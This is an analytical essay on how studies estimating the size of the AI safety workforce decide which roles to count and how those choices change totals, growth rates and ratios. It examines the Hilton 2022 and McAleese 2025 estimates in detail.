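# Who counts as working on AI safety: governance, advocacy, field-building and operations roles in headcount studies

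## The jobs in question and the ways to divide them

AI safety is work to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, for instance because people lose control of AI systems or because a small group uses them to seize power. Scientists who study AI models do part of this work, and policy analysts, lobbyists, video producers, funders, course organisers and office managers do the rest. People inside and outside the field have tried to estimate its size since at least 2017, and anyone who does so must decide which of these jobs to count. Estimates published between 2023 and 2026 range from a few hundred people to a few thousand. Some of that spread is due to growth and some to uncertainty, but a good part comes from differences in which jobs were counted.

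### Seven kinds of worker

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems themselves safe. They work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). One example is Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind and has been a safety researcher since 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, supplies much of the evidence on who works in the field through its articles, job board and estimates.

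Governance researchers study the laws, policies, institutions and strategies that bear on AI risk. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a study of whether AI could drive humanity extinct through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering. Lobbyists and campaigners take proposals to the people who can act on them. In 2024 staff of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, visited congressional offices and explained that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

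Advocacy consists of lobbying, campaigning and communications. Communicators explain AI risk to a wider audience. The production team for a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, for example, included two producers, six video editors and a camera operator.

Grantmakers find, assess or create projects for a funder to support. Asya Bergal does this at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Training-program staff run the courses and fellowships through which many people enter the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses on AI safety, has a team of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people. Operations workers handle an organisation's finance, hiring, legal work and events. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, advertised for an "Executive Operations Assistant" in 2026.

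These kinds of job overlap in practice. Field-building usually means bringing people and organisations into the field through fellowships, courses and career advice, but 80,000 Hours also uses the term for grantmaking, public communications and the management of technical researchers. It cites a vacancy at IAPS, a policy institute, as evidence that both field-builders and operations staff are hard to hire. IAPS's fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round, while the institute heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run it. That job fits both descriptions, so researchers who count field-building and operations separately would have to choose which category to put it in.

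### People, hours and labels

Most headcount studies report full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time employees make one. Short programmes therefore look much smaller when measured in FTEs than in people. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If every fellowship ran full-time for three months, they would amount to 500 FTEs, or fewer if some fellows took part alongside a job or degree.

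There are three common ways to decide whose hours to count. The quickest is to count by employer, which means listing the AI safety organisations and adding up their staff, as Stephen McAleese did in 2025. This method counts an accountant at a safety nonprofit in full but may leave out a professor who studies AI safety in an ordinary computer science department.

Counting by job title means reading staff pages and sorting people into researchers, communications directors and so on. Titles are public, so the method is easy to check, but it puts each person in only one category. Job advertisements suggest that a single category can fit a job poorly. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) used the skill labels that the 80,000 Hours job board attaches to each vacancy. The shares for the skills add up to well over 100% because some vacancies have two or three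 labels.

Counting by task means adding up the time people spend on relevant work, whoever employs them. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) took this approach for 80,000 Hours. It included only time spent on work related to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. It excluded people still training for a safety career, so it would presumably have left out most of the 2,000 fellows. It also excluded engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems.

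Of the three methods, the task count comes closest to what most readers want to know, but it is the hardest to carry out because nobody has time sheets for the field. Hilton worked largely from lists of organisations and their staff, and estimated the relevant share by judgement.

Researchers who study the wider AI labour market face the same difficulty. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts a job as AI development only if it requires specialised knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This definition is based on tasks, so it would exclude a recruiter at an AI company. CSET trained a machine-learning classifier to apply the definition to American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, so each job is classified by the tasks the employer chose to describe in the advertisement.

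### Four dividing lines

Once a study has a list of people or FTEs, it still has to sort them. Four lines recur in the literature.

The division between technical and non-technical work separates technical safety research from everything else. 80,000 Hours uses it when it defines AI safety to include both technical research and non-technical work such as policy.

Dividing jobs into research and non-research puts governance researchers in the same group as technical ones. Kairos and Constellation use this division when they compare their 2,000 research fellows with about 300 fellows in non-research programmes.

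The distinction between direct and complementary work comes from 80,000 Hours. Its problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* lists technical, strategy and policy research as ways to work on AI risk, followed by "complementary roles" that support such work. Hilton also counts advocacy as direct work, and estimates that about 400 people do direct work and about 800 are in complementary roles.

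The distinction between central and supportive work comes from an argument about staffing in AI governance. Central work achieves the goal directly, and supportive work makes the people doing central work more effective. Those who use this distinction generally define the goal as changing the law or the incentives of AI companies, which makes advocacy central and governance research supportive.

Governance researchers are "non-technical" but not "non-research", though people in the field sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. For example, a policy researcher at a think tank and the manager of a fellowship for young researchers are both non-technical, but only the policy researcher does research, so the second dividing line separates them. The third does too, because the policy researcher's work is direct and the manager's is complementary. The fourth puts them on the same side, since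 neither lobbies legislators. A claim that the field has too many or too few "non-technical people" therefore covers both workers, while the same claim about "non-research people" covers only the manager.

### An invented organisation of 20

Suppose an organisation employs 20 people full-time: 9 technical researchers, 3 policy researchers, 2 communicators, 2 programme managers who run a fellowship, and 4 operations staff. The communicators explain AI risk to officials and the public, so their work is advocacy. The organisation would contribute to a headcount as follows.

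| What the study counts | Who is in | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | Everyone | 20 | 0 |
| Technical work | Technical researchers | 9 | 11 |
| Research | Technical and policy researchers | 12 | 8 |
| Direct work | All researchers and the communicators | 14 | 6 |
| Central work, if the goal is safer AI models | Technical researchers | 9 | 11 |
| Central work, if the goal is new laws | Communicators | 2 | 18 |

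The same 20 people can add anywhere from 2 to 20 to a published total. The last two rows show a problem specific to separating central from supportive work, which can't be done without first agreeing on the goal. In an organisation that does both technical and policy work, even the staff may not agree. The argument this division comes from covers only people in governance and leaves out technical researchers, which avoids the problem. Here that leaves 2 central workers and 3 supportive researchers, not counting the staff who run the office.

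Several of the other figures depend on details missing from a staff page. If the communicators mostly wrote the newsletter and advertised vacancies, they would be support staff, and the direct-work count would fall from 14 to 12. If the 9 technical researchers each spent one day a week on commercial contracts unrelated to risk, a count by task would give 7.2 technical FTEs, while a count by title would still give 9.

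### Totals, growth rates and ratios

Published headcounts usually support a claim that the field is neglected. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* put the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand" and argued that this was far too few. A month later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made much the same argument in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, writing that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The two figures differ by perhaps a factor of ten, but they need not conflict, because Olson roughly estimated safety roles inside the companies that build AI, whereas 80,000 Hours estimated the number of people working on the problem anywhere.

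Readers also need something to compare a total with. When Hilton published the figure of 400, a reader called Sanjay asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted it to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed a minimum, judging by the resources that similar problems had required. The 2026 figure from 80,000 Hours would roughly meet that minimum, while Hilton's 400 would fall far short. But the minimum and the two counts may not include the same jobs, so these figures alone don't show that the field reached an adequate size in three years.

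Growth rates support a different claim, that the field is catching up or that efforts to expand it have worked. 80,000 Hours describes growth from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of it to field-building. The 2017 figure comes from an estimate by Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, and the 2025 figure comes from McAleese, so the comparison is valid only to the extent that both counted the same kinds of jobs.

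The same article reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field has just over a thousand people, most of them would be former students of this one course provider, founded in 2021. It seems more likely that the figure for former students includes many jobs that the total leaves out, though growth since 2025 could explain part of the discrepancy.

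The invented organisation's growth rate depends heavily on which roles are counted. Suppose it hires 2 more communicators and 4 more programme managers in a year, and nobody leaves. Its total staff grows by 30%, from 20 to 26, while the number in direct work grows by 14%, from 14 to 16. The number in non-research roles grows by 75%, from 8 to 14, and the number in research does not grow. Someone could accurately cite this organisation as evidence of either a booming field or stagnant research.

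Headcount ratios are the usual evidence for a talent bottleneck, the claim that a shortage of one kind of worker limits the field more than a shortage of money, ideas or other workers. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in US AI safety as a sign that the field rewards research too much, and concludes that extra effort would do more good in advocacy. The ratio counts only governance staff, and including technical researchers would raise it considerably.

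Before the new hires, the invented organisation has 1.5 policy researchers for each communicator. Counting technical researchers as well raises the ratio to 6, which looks more like a shortage of communicators. If 7 of the 9 technical researchers left, that ratio would fall to 2.5, but officials would hear no more about AI risk than before. Inferring a shortage from either ratio also requires some idea of how many communicators the organisation could use.

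## The 80,000 Hours estimate: 400 direct workers and about 800 in support

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours published its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, in which Benjamin Hilton put the number of people working directly on the problem at about 300, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. That estimate took three or four hours. Hilton then spent about two days on a more careful one, and on 19 December 2022 the profile's figure changed to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. He explained the method in a post the following month and said that the change reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

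### Whom Hilton counted

Hilton included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety research or on AI strategy and governance. He left out trainees and engineers who build AI systems for other purposes. He also left out people who might lower the risk indirectly, such as those trying to prevent wars between great powers, improve how institutions make decisions, or build effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field grew. Work on AI ethics and on lesser harms from AI counted only if it seemed related to existential risk.

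These rules exclude much of field-building. When a reader asked in 2022 why only 300 people worked on AI risk after so many years of attention, Hilton replied that his definitions were strict. He would not count the time he had spent writing the profile, or anyone else at 80,000 Hours. He was less sure whether to count the operations team of an AI safety organisation, but thought that such ambiguities mattered much less than errors in the data. His later figure for support staff, almost twice the number of direct workers, suggests that this ambiguity mattered a lot.

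A reader commenting on a copy of Hilton's post on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "directly". The reader argued that many researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of the people Hilton counted, and that a count like this implies they don't belong. By this argument, when two people run much the same experiment, one can be counted and the other left out because of their employer or their reasons for doing it.

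### Three estimates combined

Hilton estimated the number of direct workers in three ways and averaged the results. One estimate used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice began in 2017. Hilton looked at how many staff and researchers it listed for each organisation, then judged how many FTEs worked directly on existential risk. Another estimate used the organisations in McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), with slightly different categories.

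The remaining estimate came from Gavin Leech, who argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that the field was less neglected than it looked, because many academics do relevant work under other names. Leech started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied that number by the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

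Here C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes existing systems safer. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

If C is 90% and the other three are 5% each, which are invented values, the relevant share is a little under 0.5%, or roughly 400 to 490 people. Raising SL to 10% doubles the result. Nobody has measured SL, and Leech warned readers not to trust the model's averages. Hilton adjusted the relevant share to fit his definitions and added an estimate for academics outside computer science.

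Leech's readers disagreed about how much this work should count. Leech assumed that each unit of it was 80% less effective than work aimed explicitly at advanced AI. One reader thought the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. Depending on the discount, the same academic might count as a full worker, a fifth of one or almost nothing.

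The table gives Hilton's mean for each estimate, with the 90% interval in brackets. The totals, shares and bottom row follow from his means.

| Estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 | 56% |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 | 85% |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 | 77% |
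| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. The cube root of 196 × 580 × 267 is about 312, and the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81 is about 107. These add up to 419, which rounds to the published 400. The technical part, 312, is about three quarters of the total, as Hilton reported.

A geometric mean gives less weight to one very high figure than an ordinary average, which here would be 458. Without Leech's estimate, the geometric means would add up to about 339, not far above the old figure of 300. Most of the increase from 300 to 400 therefore seems to depend on how many university researchers one counts as working on existential risk.

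The estimates from AI Watch and McAleese have almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but AI Watch's has nearly twice as many people in governance and strategy. One possible reason is that Rice had no firm criteria for inclusion. If an organisation worked on global catastrophic risks in general and Rice couldn't tell which staff worked on AI, Rice added them all to the database. Hilton tried to correct for problems like this, but had to rely on judgement.

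None of the three estimates has a separate figure for advocacy. Hilton described the non-technical quarter as a mixture of governance research and advocacy but didn't say how many people did each, so readers can't use his estimate to work out the ratio of researchers to advocates.

### How Hilton estimated support staff

To estimate the number of support workers, Hilton again used AI Watch, selecting relevant organisations with enough data on their researchers. He calculated the ratio of researchers to total staff at each one in 2022, averaged these ratios, and applied the average to the whole field. His mean estimate was 770 FTEs, which he rounded to 800, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

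The arithmetic helps explain the wide interval. If researchers make up a share r of all staff, there are (1 ÷ r) − 1 support workers per researcher. With 400 researchers, the field has 44 support workers if the share is 90%, 400 if it is 50%, and almost 2,300 if it is 15%. It would have only 2 if the share were 99.5%, which would mean that hardly any organisation had support staff.

Organisations differ a lot in how many non-researchers they employ, so the share of staff who are researchers was very uncertain. The calculation combines this share with the number of direct workers, which was also uncertain. Hilton assumed that the share followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has no upper limit. When the spread is large, the curve gives some weight to shares near or even above 100%, although an organisation can't have more researchers than staff. The lower end of the interval may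 be mostly a result of this assumption.

Averaging the ratios also gives a small organisation as much weight as a large one. If one organisation has 2 researchers and no other staff, and another has 20 researchers among 100 staff, the average of their ratios is 60%, which implies about 270 support workers for a field of 400 researchers. But only 22 of the 102 people are researchers, and that proportion implies about 1,450 support workers.

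Hilton's method also works only if the organisations with good data resemble the rest of the field. That seems doubtful for independent researchers, who have no support staff, and for academics, who share administrators with a whole university. On the database's undated "About" page, Rice wrote that many start and end dates were missing, which makes it hard to tell who was on staff in 2022. Rice included people who did general work such as office management but left out funders, so grantmakers at funding organisations would be largely absent from the 800.

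The support category is a little confused. A communications director would count as support under the ratio because they are not a researcher, although Hilton counted advocacy as direct work. 80,000 Hours gave journalism and earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) as examples of complementary roles, but a ratio based on the staff of AI safety organisations would exclude most people who do either. Official statistics on research have a written rule about which support staff to include, but Hilton had no similar rule to follow.

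### 300, 400 or 1,200

Hilton's exercise gives three different sizes for the field:

| Line | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | about 300 | 100% |
| All direct work | about 400 | about 75% |
| Direct and complementary work | about 1,200 | about 25% |

Without support staff, three quarters of the people working on AI safety in 2022 were in technical roles. Including support staff lowers that share to one quarter. The combined total of about 1,200 is above Hilton's interval for direct work, which runs from 200 to 1,000. He meant that interval to cover uncertainty about the data and about what counts as working "directly", but not about whether to include support staff.

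The count of direct workers was the one people repeated. Hilton opened his post with the change from 300 to 400 and mentioned the 800 support workers only further down. Sanjay, the reader who asked how large the field ought to be, started from 400. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours cited the earlier version of the count, about 300 people in 2022, compared it with McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100, and wrote that the number had clearly grown a lot.

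That comparison makes the field look 3.7 times as large as in 2022. Starting from 400 makes it 2.75 times as large. But McAleese added up the staff of whole organisations in 2025, and the nearest equivalent in Hilton's work is the combined total of 1,200 direct and support workers, which would mean no growth. That is hard to believe given how many organisations have appeared since, and the figure for support staff is far too uncertain to show a decline. Hilton's estimate is therefore a poor starting point for measuring growth.

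### Whether a better count would have mattered

Hilton stopped after two days because he doubted that more work would improve the estimate enough to affect anyone's decisions. He wrote that going from 300 to 400 was a large proportional change, but that the field was highly neglected either way. He added that errors in the data would be hard to fix and that any estimate would still involve a lot of subjective judgement.

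The argument holds up well for his question of whether AI risk is neglected. 80,000 Hours often compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That figure includes all of the charity's staff, so it should be compared with 1,200 people, not 400. According to 80,000 Hours, the charity also says it employs over 1,000 scientists, who could be compared with the 300 or 400. In both comparisons, the charity had roughly three times as many people as the AI safety field.

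In a note to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. On that assumption, an extra person does a third as much good in a field of 1,200 as in a field of 400. 80,000 Hours also thinks that work on AI risk could plausibly do 100 times as much good as work on global health. Even if that advantage fell to 33 times, its advice on which problem to choose would probably stay the same.

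Hilton's argument is much weaker for claims about which kind of worker is scarce. In the August 2022 version, about a third of the 300 direct workers were in governance research or advocacy. In the December version, it was about a quarter of 400. Their number stayed at about 100 while their share fell, and Hilton said that the field had not notably changed. The new method alone could have made a shortage in governance look more likely in December than in August.

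The three estimates behind the 400 also differ in the balance between roles, implying 1.3, 3.3 and 5.8 technical workers for each person in governance and strategy. The range for support staff is wider, from practically none to more than five per direct worker. These figures are equally consistent with a serious shortage of operations staff and a large surplus.

In the 2022 discussion, Hilton named mentoring capacity as a bottleneck, because the field had very few senior people to help others enter it. He added that it was unclear how much of their time the 300 should spend on mentoring. His estimate doesn't separate senior people from junior ones, so it can't be used to gauge mentoring capacity.

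Some of the errors also look easier to fix than he suggested. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post reported that AI Watch appeared to lack Conjecture, ARC, Apart Research and GovAI. GovAI is a governance research organisation, so leaving it out would especially lower the governance figure. Checking their staff pages would have taken an afternoon at most. Adding the missing staff would hardly have changed the case that AI risk is neglected, but it could have noticeably changed the balance between roles.

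### What 80,000 Hours says now

The current figure of "a few thousand" comes from an article by Zershaaneh Qureshi that 80,000 Hours published on 24 February 2026. It covers people who focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The definition depends on the subject of the work, not the role, so a lobbyist or an operations manager could presumably qualify. 80,000 Hours gives no uncertainty range or breakdown by role. It says its figure is higher than McAleese's 1,100 because he included only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. In its article on power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours adds that not all of the few thousand work on that risk.

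In its career guide, 80,000 Hours gives a lower figure, around 1,000, for the narrower group of people who research AI alignment and control. Control means safeguards that limit the damage if an AI system turns out to have the wrong goals. The supporting note cites McAleese's 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, but describes all of them as researchers. Alignment and control are technical subjects, so the number that fits the guide's wording is closer to 600.

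A reader asked Todd whether anyone had counted the people working on each kind of AI risk. He replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, but that they were still unpublished. He was fairly confident, from his own knowledge of the organisations, that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people were working on misalignment.

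## McAleese's 2025 count: sorting whole organisations

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese published *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an update of the 2022 post that was one of Hilton's three sources. McAleese counted 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations and 489 FTEs at 45 non-technical ones, and rounded these to 600 and 500. His two tables list each organisation's founding year, category and estimated number of FTEs. Readers who would classify an organisation differently can therefore move it to the other table and recalculate the totals, which Hilton's estimate doesn't allow.

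McAleese later revised both totals. A reader had noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. The reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, and McAleese replied that it was a mistake. The revised table has a single row of 30 for Apart, and the technical total is now 604. The non-technical total is now 500 at 49 organisations, but the table in the post still has the old 45 rows and 489 FTEs, so it doesn't show where the extra 11 come from.

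The arithmetic is mostly correct. The rows of the first technical table add up to 649, four more than the printed total of 645. The revised rows add up to 629, which matches McAleese's text. Subtracting 25 FTEs at three organisations that he lists as closed in 2024 leaves 604.

### How McAleese found organisations and guessed their size

McAleese built his lists with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, also gave him data on organisations. An EA Forum reader asked about the criteria for inclusion, and McAleese gave no rule more precise than that he had included the organisations he could find that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it, through research or work such as governance and advocacy.

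McAleese estimated an organisation's size by looking at its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the people associated with them. He called the final number "an intuitive guess based on this information". The tables support this description, since 29 of the 45 non-technical figures are multiples of five, compared with about nine expected by chance.

For the companies that build AI, he instead used published research agendas and results, and tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. For non-technical organisations with broad interests, he guessed what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety. Both adjustments depend on the subject people work on, and he described none based on their role.

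### Support staff take their employer's label

The count therefore classifies staff as technical or non-technical mostly by their organisation. An accountant counts as technical at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but as non-technical at GovAI. The invented organisation of 20 described earlier would probably enter the technical table as 20 FTEs, although only 9 of its staff do technical research.

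McAleese did divide a few organisations between his two tables. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has 50 FTEs in the technical table and 25 in the other. He also split OpenAI (15 and 10), Google DeepMind (30 and 10), the Center for AI Safety (5 and 5) and Epoch AI, a forecasting organisation (5 and 20). Together these five have 175 FTEs, about 16% of the field by his count. He split the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by date instead, with 10 technical FTEs up to 2024 and 5 in advocacy from then on.

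Support staff seem to count differently depending on where they work. A lawyer at Anthropic is excluded because they are not on a technical safety team, while a lawyer at a small safety nonprofit is probably included. The technical total therefore combines research teams at large companies with all staff at small organisations.

Nobody has estimated how many support workers the technical total contains. If they made up a fifth of it, about 120 of the 604 FTEs would be non-technical by role. Moving them to the non-technical total would give around 480 technical FTEs and 620 non-technical ones, without changing how McAleese classified any organisation.

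### What the 489 non-technical FTEs consist of

Each row of the non-technical table has a one- or two-word label. Adding up the rows under each label gives the following breakdown.

| McAleese's label | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | 46% | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | 33% | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
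| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | 16% | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | 4% | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and watchdog | 2 | 6 | 1% | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |
| Total | 45 | 489 | 100% | |

"Governance" covers several kinds of work. It includes both a GovAI researcher writing about how to regulate AI and a Brussels official applying the EU's AI law, though only the researcher does governance research. At least 85 of the 223 FTEs are at government bodies (the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart). Another 20 are at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The remaining 118 are at institutes, associations and nonprofits, the largest of which is GovAI, with 40.

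Some of the other labels are also debatable. Encode AI, which campaigns for AI legislation, is labelled "governance", while the AI Futures Project, best known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, is labelled "advocacy". The labels affect the ratio of researchers to advocates, which is about 2 to 1 if only the "research" label counts as research and almost 5 to 1 if "governance" counts too.

The table has no category for field-building, grantmaking or operations. It lists Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) under "research" with 15 FTEs, although the organisation publishes some research but mainly makes grants. One claim that the field has too few grantmakers uses McAleese's total as its denominator, even though Open Philanthropy is the only large philanthropic funder in his tables.

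### Moving the training and hosting organisations

Three rows in the technical table belong to organisations that mainly train or host researchers. MATS, with 20 FTEs, matches aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. Constellation, with 18, runs fellowships and a shared office in Berkeley. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has 10 and provides office space for researchers and training programmes in London. McAleese put all three under "misc technical AI safety research".

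MATS is the clearest example of this difficulty. According to Kidd, a typical cohort has more than 100 fellows, so the 20 FTEs appear to be MATS staff. If so, the technical total includes the people who select fellows, organise the programme and help with projects, but leaves out the fellows, who do most of the research.

These organisations' 48 FTEs belong in the non-technical table if organisations are sorted by what their staff do. Kidd's November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders* supports moving them there, since it lists MATS, Constellation and LISA among the field's significant field-building organisations. It also lists Apart Research and PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other disciplines. Those two have another 35 FTEs between them.

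| | Technical | Non-technical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 620 | 489 | 131 more technical |
| Revised version | 604 | 500 | 104 more technical |
| After moving MATS, Constellation and LISA | 556 | 548 | 8 more technical |
| After also moving Apart Research and PIBBSS | 521 | 583 | 62 more non-technical |

The first three moves almost eliminate the technical lead, and the other two reverse it. In the first version, moving the three organisations and deleting one of Apart's two rows would have had a similar effect, leaving 562 or 532 technical FTEs, depending on which row was wrong, against 537 non-technical ones.

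The case for moving Apart is weaker than for moving MATS, because Apart publishes its own research. Some of LISA's 10 could also be researchers who work in its office, in which case they should stay in the technical count. But a lead of 104 that depends on how five organisations are classified is too weak to support a claim that the field is mainly technical.

Dividing the field into research and non-research gives very different proportions. Suppose the three training bodies and Open Philanthropy all count as non-research. The 556 remaining technical FTEs, the other 146 under the "research" label and Epoch's 20 forecasters add up to 722, or 65% of the revised total of 1,104. If everyone under "governance" also counts as a researcher, the figure rises to 945, or 86%. The true share is probably between these two figures, before subtracting the support staff at research organisations. It is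 therefore accurate to say both that about half the field is non-technical and that a clear majority of it works for organisations that do research.

### Readers' objections

Ben, a reader who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. In Ben's area, academic technical research, a lot of safety work happens in groups that don't call themselves safety groups. Some employees of safety organisations don't work on safety, but Ben expected the count to leave out more people than it wrongly included.

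McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the field. He said his count would leave out, for example, someone who identifies as a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmark tests and new alignment methods. Ben answered that the count would also miss people who work almost entirely on safety in departments not labelled as safety.

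McAleese already suspected in a comment on the 2024 forum question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations connected with effective altruism, so the true number could be much higher than his model implied. His 2025 tables include more than a dozen university groups, but most are listed under one professor's name, with between 3 and 15 FTEs.

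Other objections came from people who knew a particular organisation. Ben put CHAI at about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Both corrections would raise the technical total.

Sean, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, suggested a correction that would lower the non-technical total. The table gives the centre 25 FTEs, but the centre covers a broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics. Sean thought perhaps a quarter of this work, or about 6 FTEs, was relevant to governing the most powerful AI systems. Sean expected the same problem at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 FTEs in the table. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation, might have guessed too high in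 some cases, and could lower the centre's figure.

These three corrections partly offset the reclassification above. Adding 8 FTEs for CHAI and 10 for DeepMind, and subtracting 19 for the Leverhulme Centre, would give 622 technical and 481 non-technical FTEs. Also moving MATS, Constellation and LISA to the non-technical side would give 574 and 529, a technical lead of 45, which is less than half the published lead. However, insiders corrected the figures for only a few of the more than 100 organisations, and those errors were large. CHAI's true size was almost twice the estimate, and the Leverhulme Centre's relevant staff were about a quarter of the estimate.

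Sean also questioned why McAleese had treated the AI companies differently from one another, and saw a case for including all or none of them. McAleese promised to add more of them to the non-technical list. The printed non-technical table has rows for the governance staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, but none for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's 40 technical FTEs are listed under "interpretability", so its policy team appears in neither table.

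The technical figures for these companies also look low. Olson's column, as summarised in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, counts about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000. McAleese's two tables list 105 FTEs at the same companies. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where Mentat reports roughly 200 safety staff and McAleese lists 25.

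Growth can hardly explain an eightfold difference, even though Olson wrote six months later and the companies were growing quickly. The definition of a safety role probably matters more. As Mentat points out, Olson's column doesn't define one, and alignment research, policy work and "trust and safety" (stopping users from misusing a product) are different jobs. In his technical table, McAleese tried to count only dedicated technical safety and interpretability teams, and he conceded that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time. Replacing his 105 with Olson's 373 would raise his total for the field by about a quarter, to roughly 1,370, but it wouldn't show which of the additional people belong in his technical table.

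One LessWrong reader tried to infer the size of the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. His 2022 model implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new one implied more than 100. The reader thought McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and was probably still missing enough of them to raise the current figure by 50% to 100%, to roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese agreed that the longer list of organisations might explain part of the change. But he had also switched to a simpler model that gives each organisation its present size from the year it began, which raises the figures for early years even if the list stays the same. The revisions are therefore weak evidence for the reader's estimate of how many people are missing today.

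### Organisations missing from the tables

Training organisations are the most obvious gap in McAleese's count. Kidd's list of field-building organisations includes BlueDot, ARENA, ERA, LASR and Pivotal, but McAleese gives none of them its own row. Some may be in the LISA row, which he labelled "and related programs", but BlueDot is a separate organisation with its own staff. Kairos and 80,000 Hours are also absent.

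Many policy organisations are missing as well. A reader on the EA Forum was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations. McAleese replied that he had not come across them in his search and would work on including them. Some or all of them may be among the four organisations he later added to the total.

McAleese's tables also omit organisations that appear in lists compiled for other purposes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on papers from a list of organisations that work on AI safety, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, neither of which has a row in the tables. The tables also leave out RAND, the Institute for Law & AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which all supplied reviewers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Supplying a reviewer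 doesn't make an institution an AI safety organisation, since the Royal Society and Deloitte did so too, but RAND has also studied AI and human extinction, so its absence is hard to justify by subject matter. The policy institute IAPS is missing too.

The tables omit the funders Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their staffs are small, so including them would add little to the overall total. It would raise any estimate of the number of grantmakers by a much larger proportion, because the tables contain so few.

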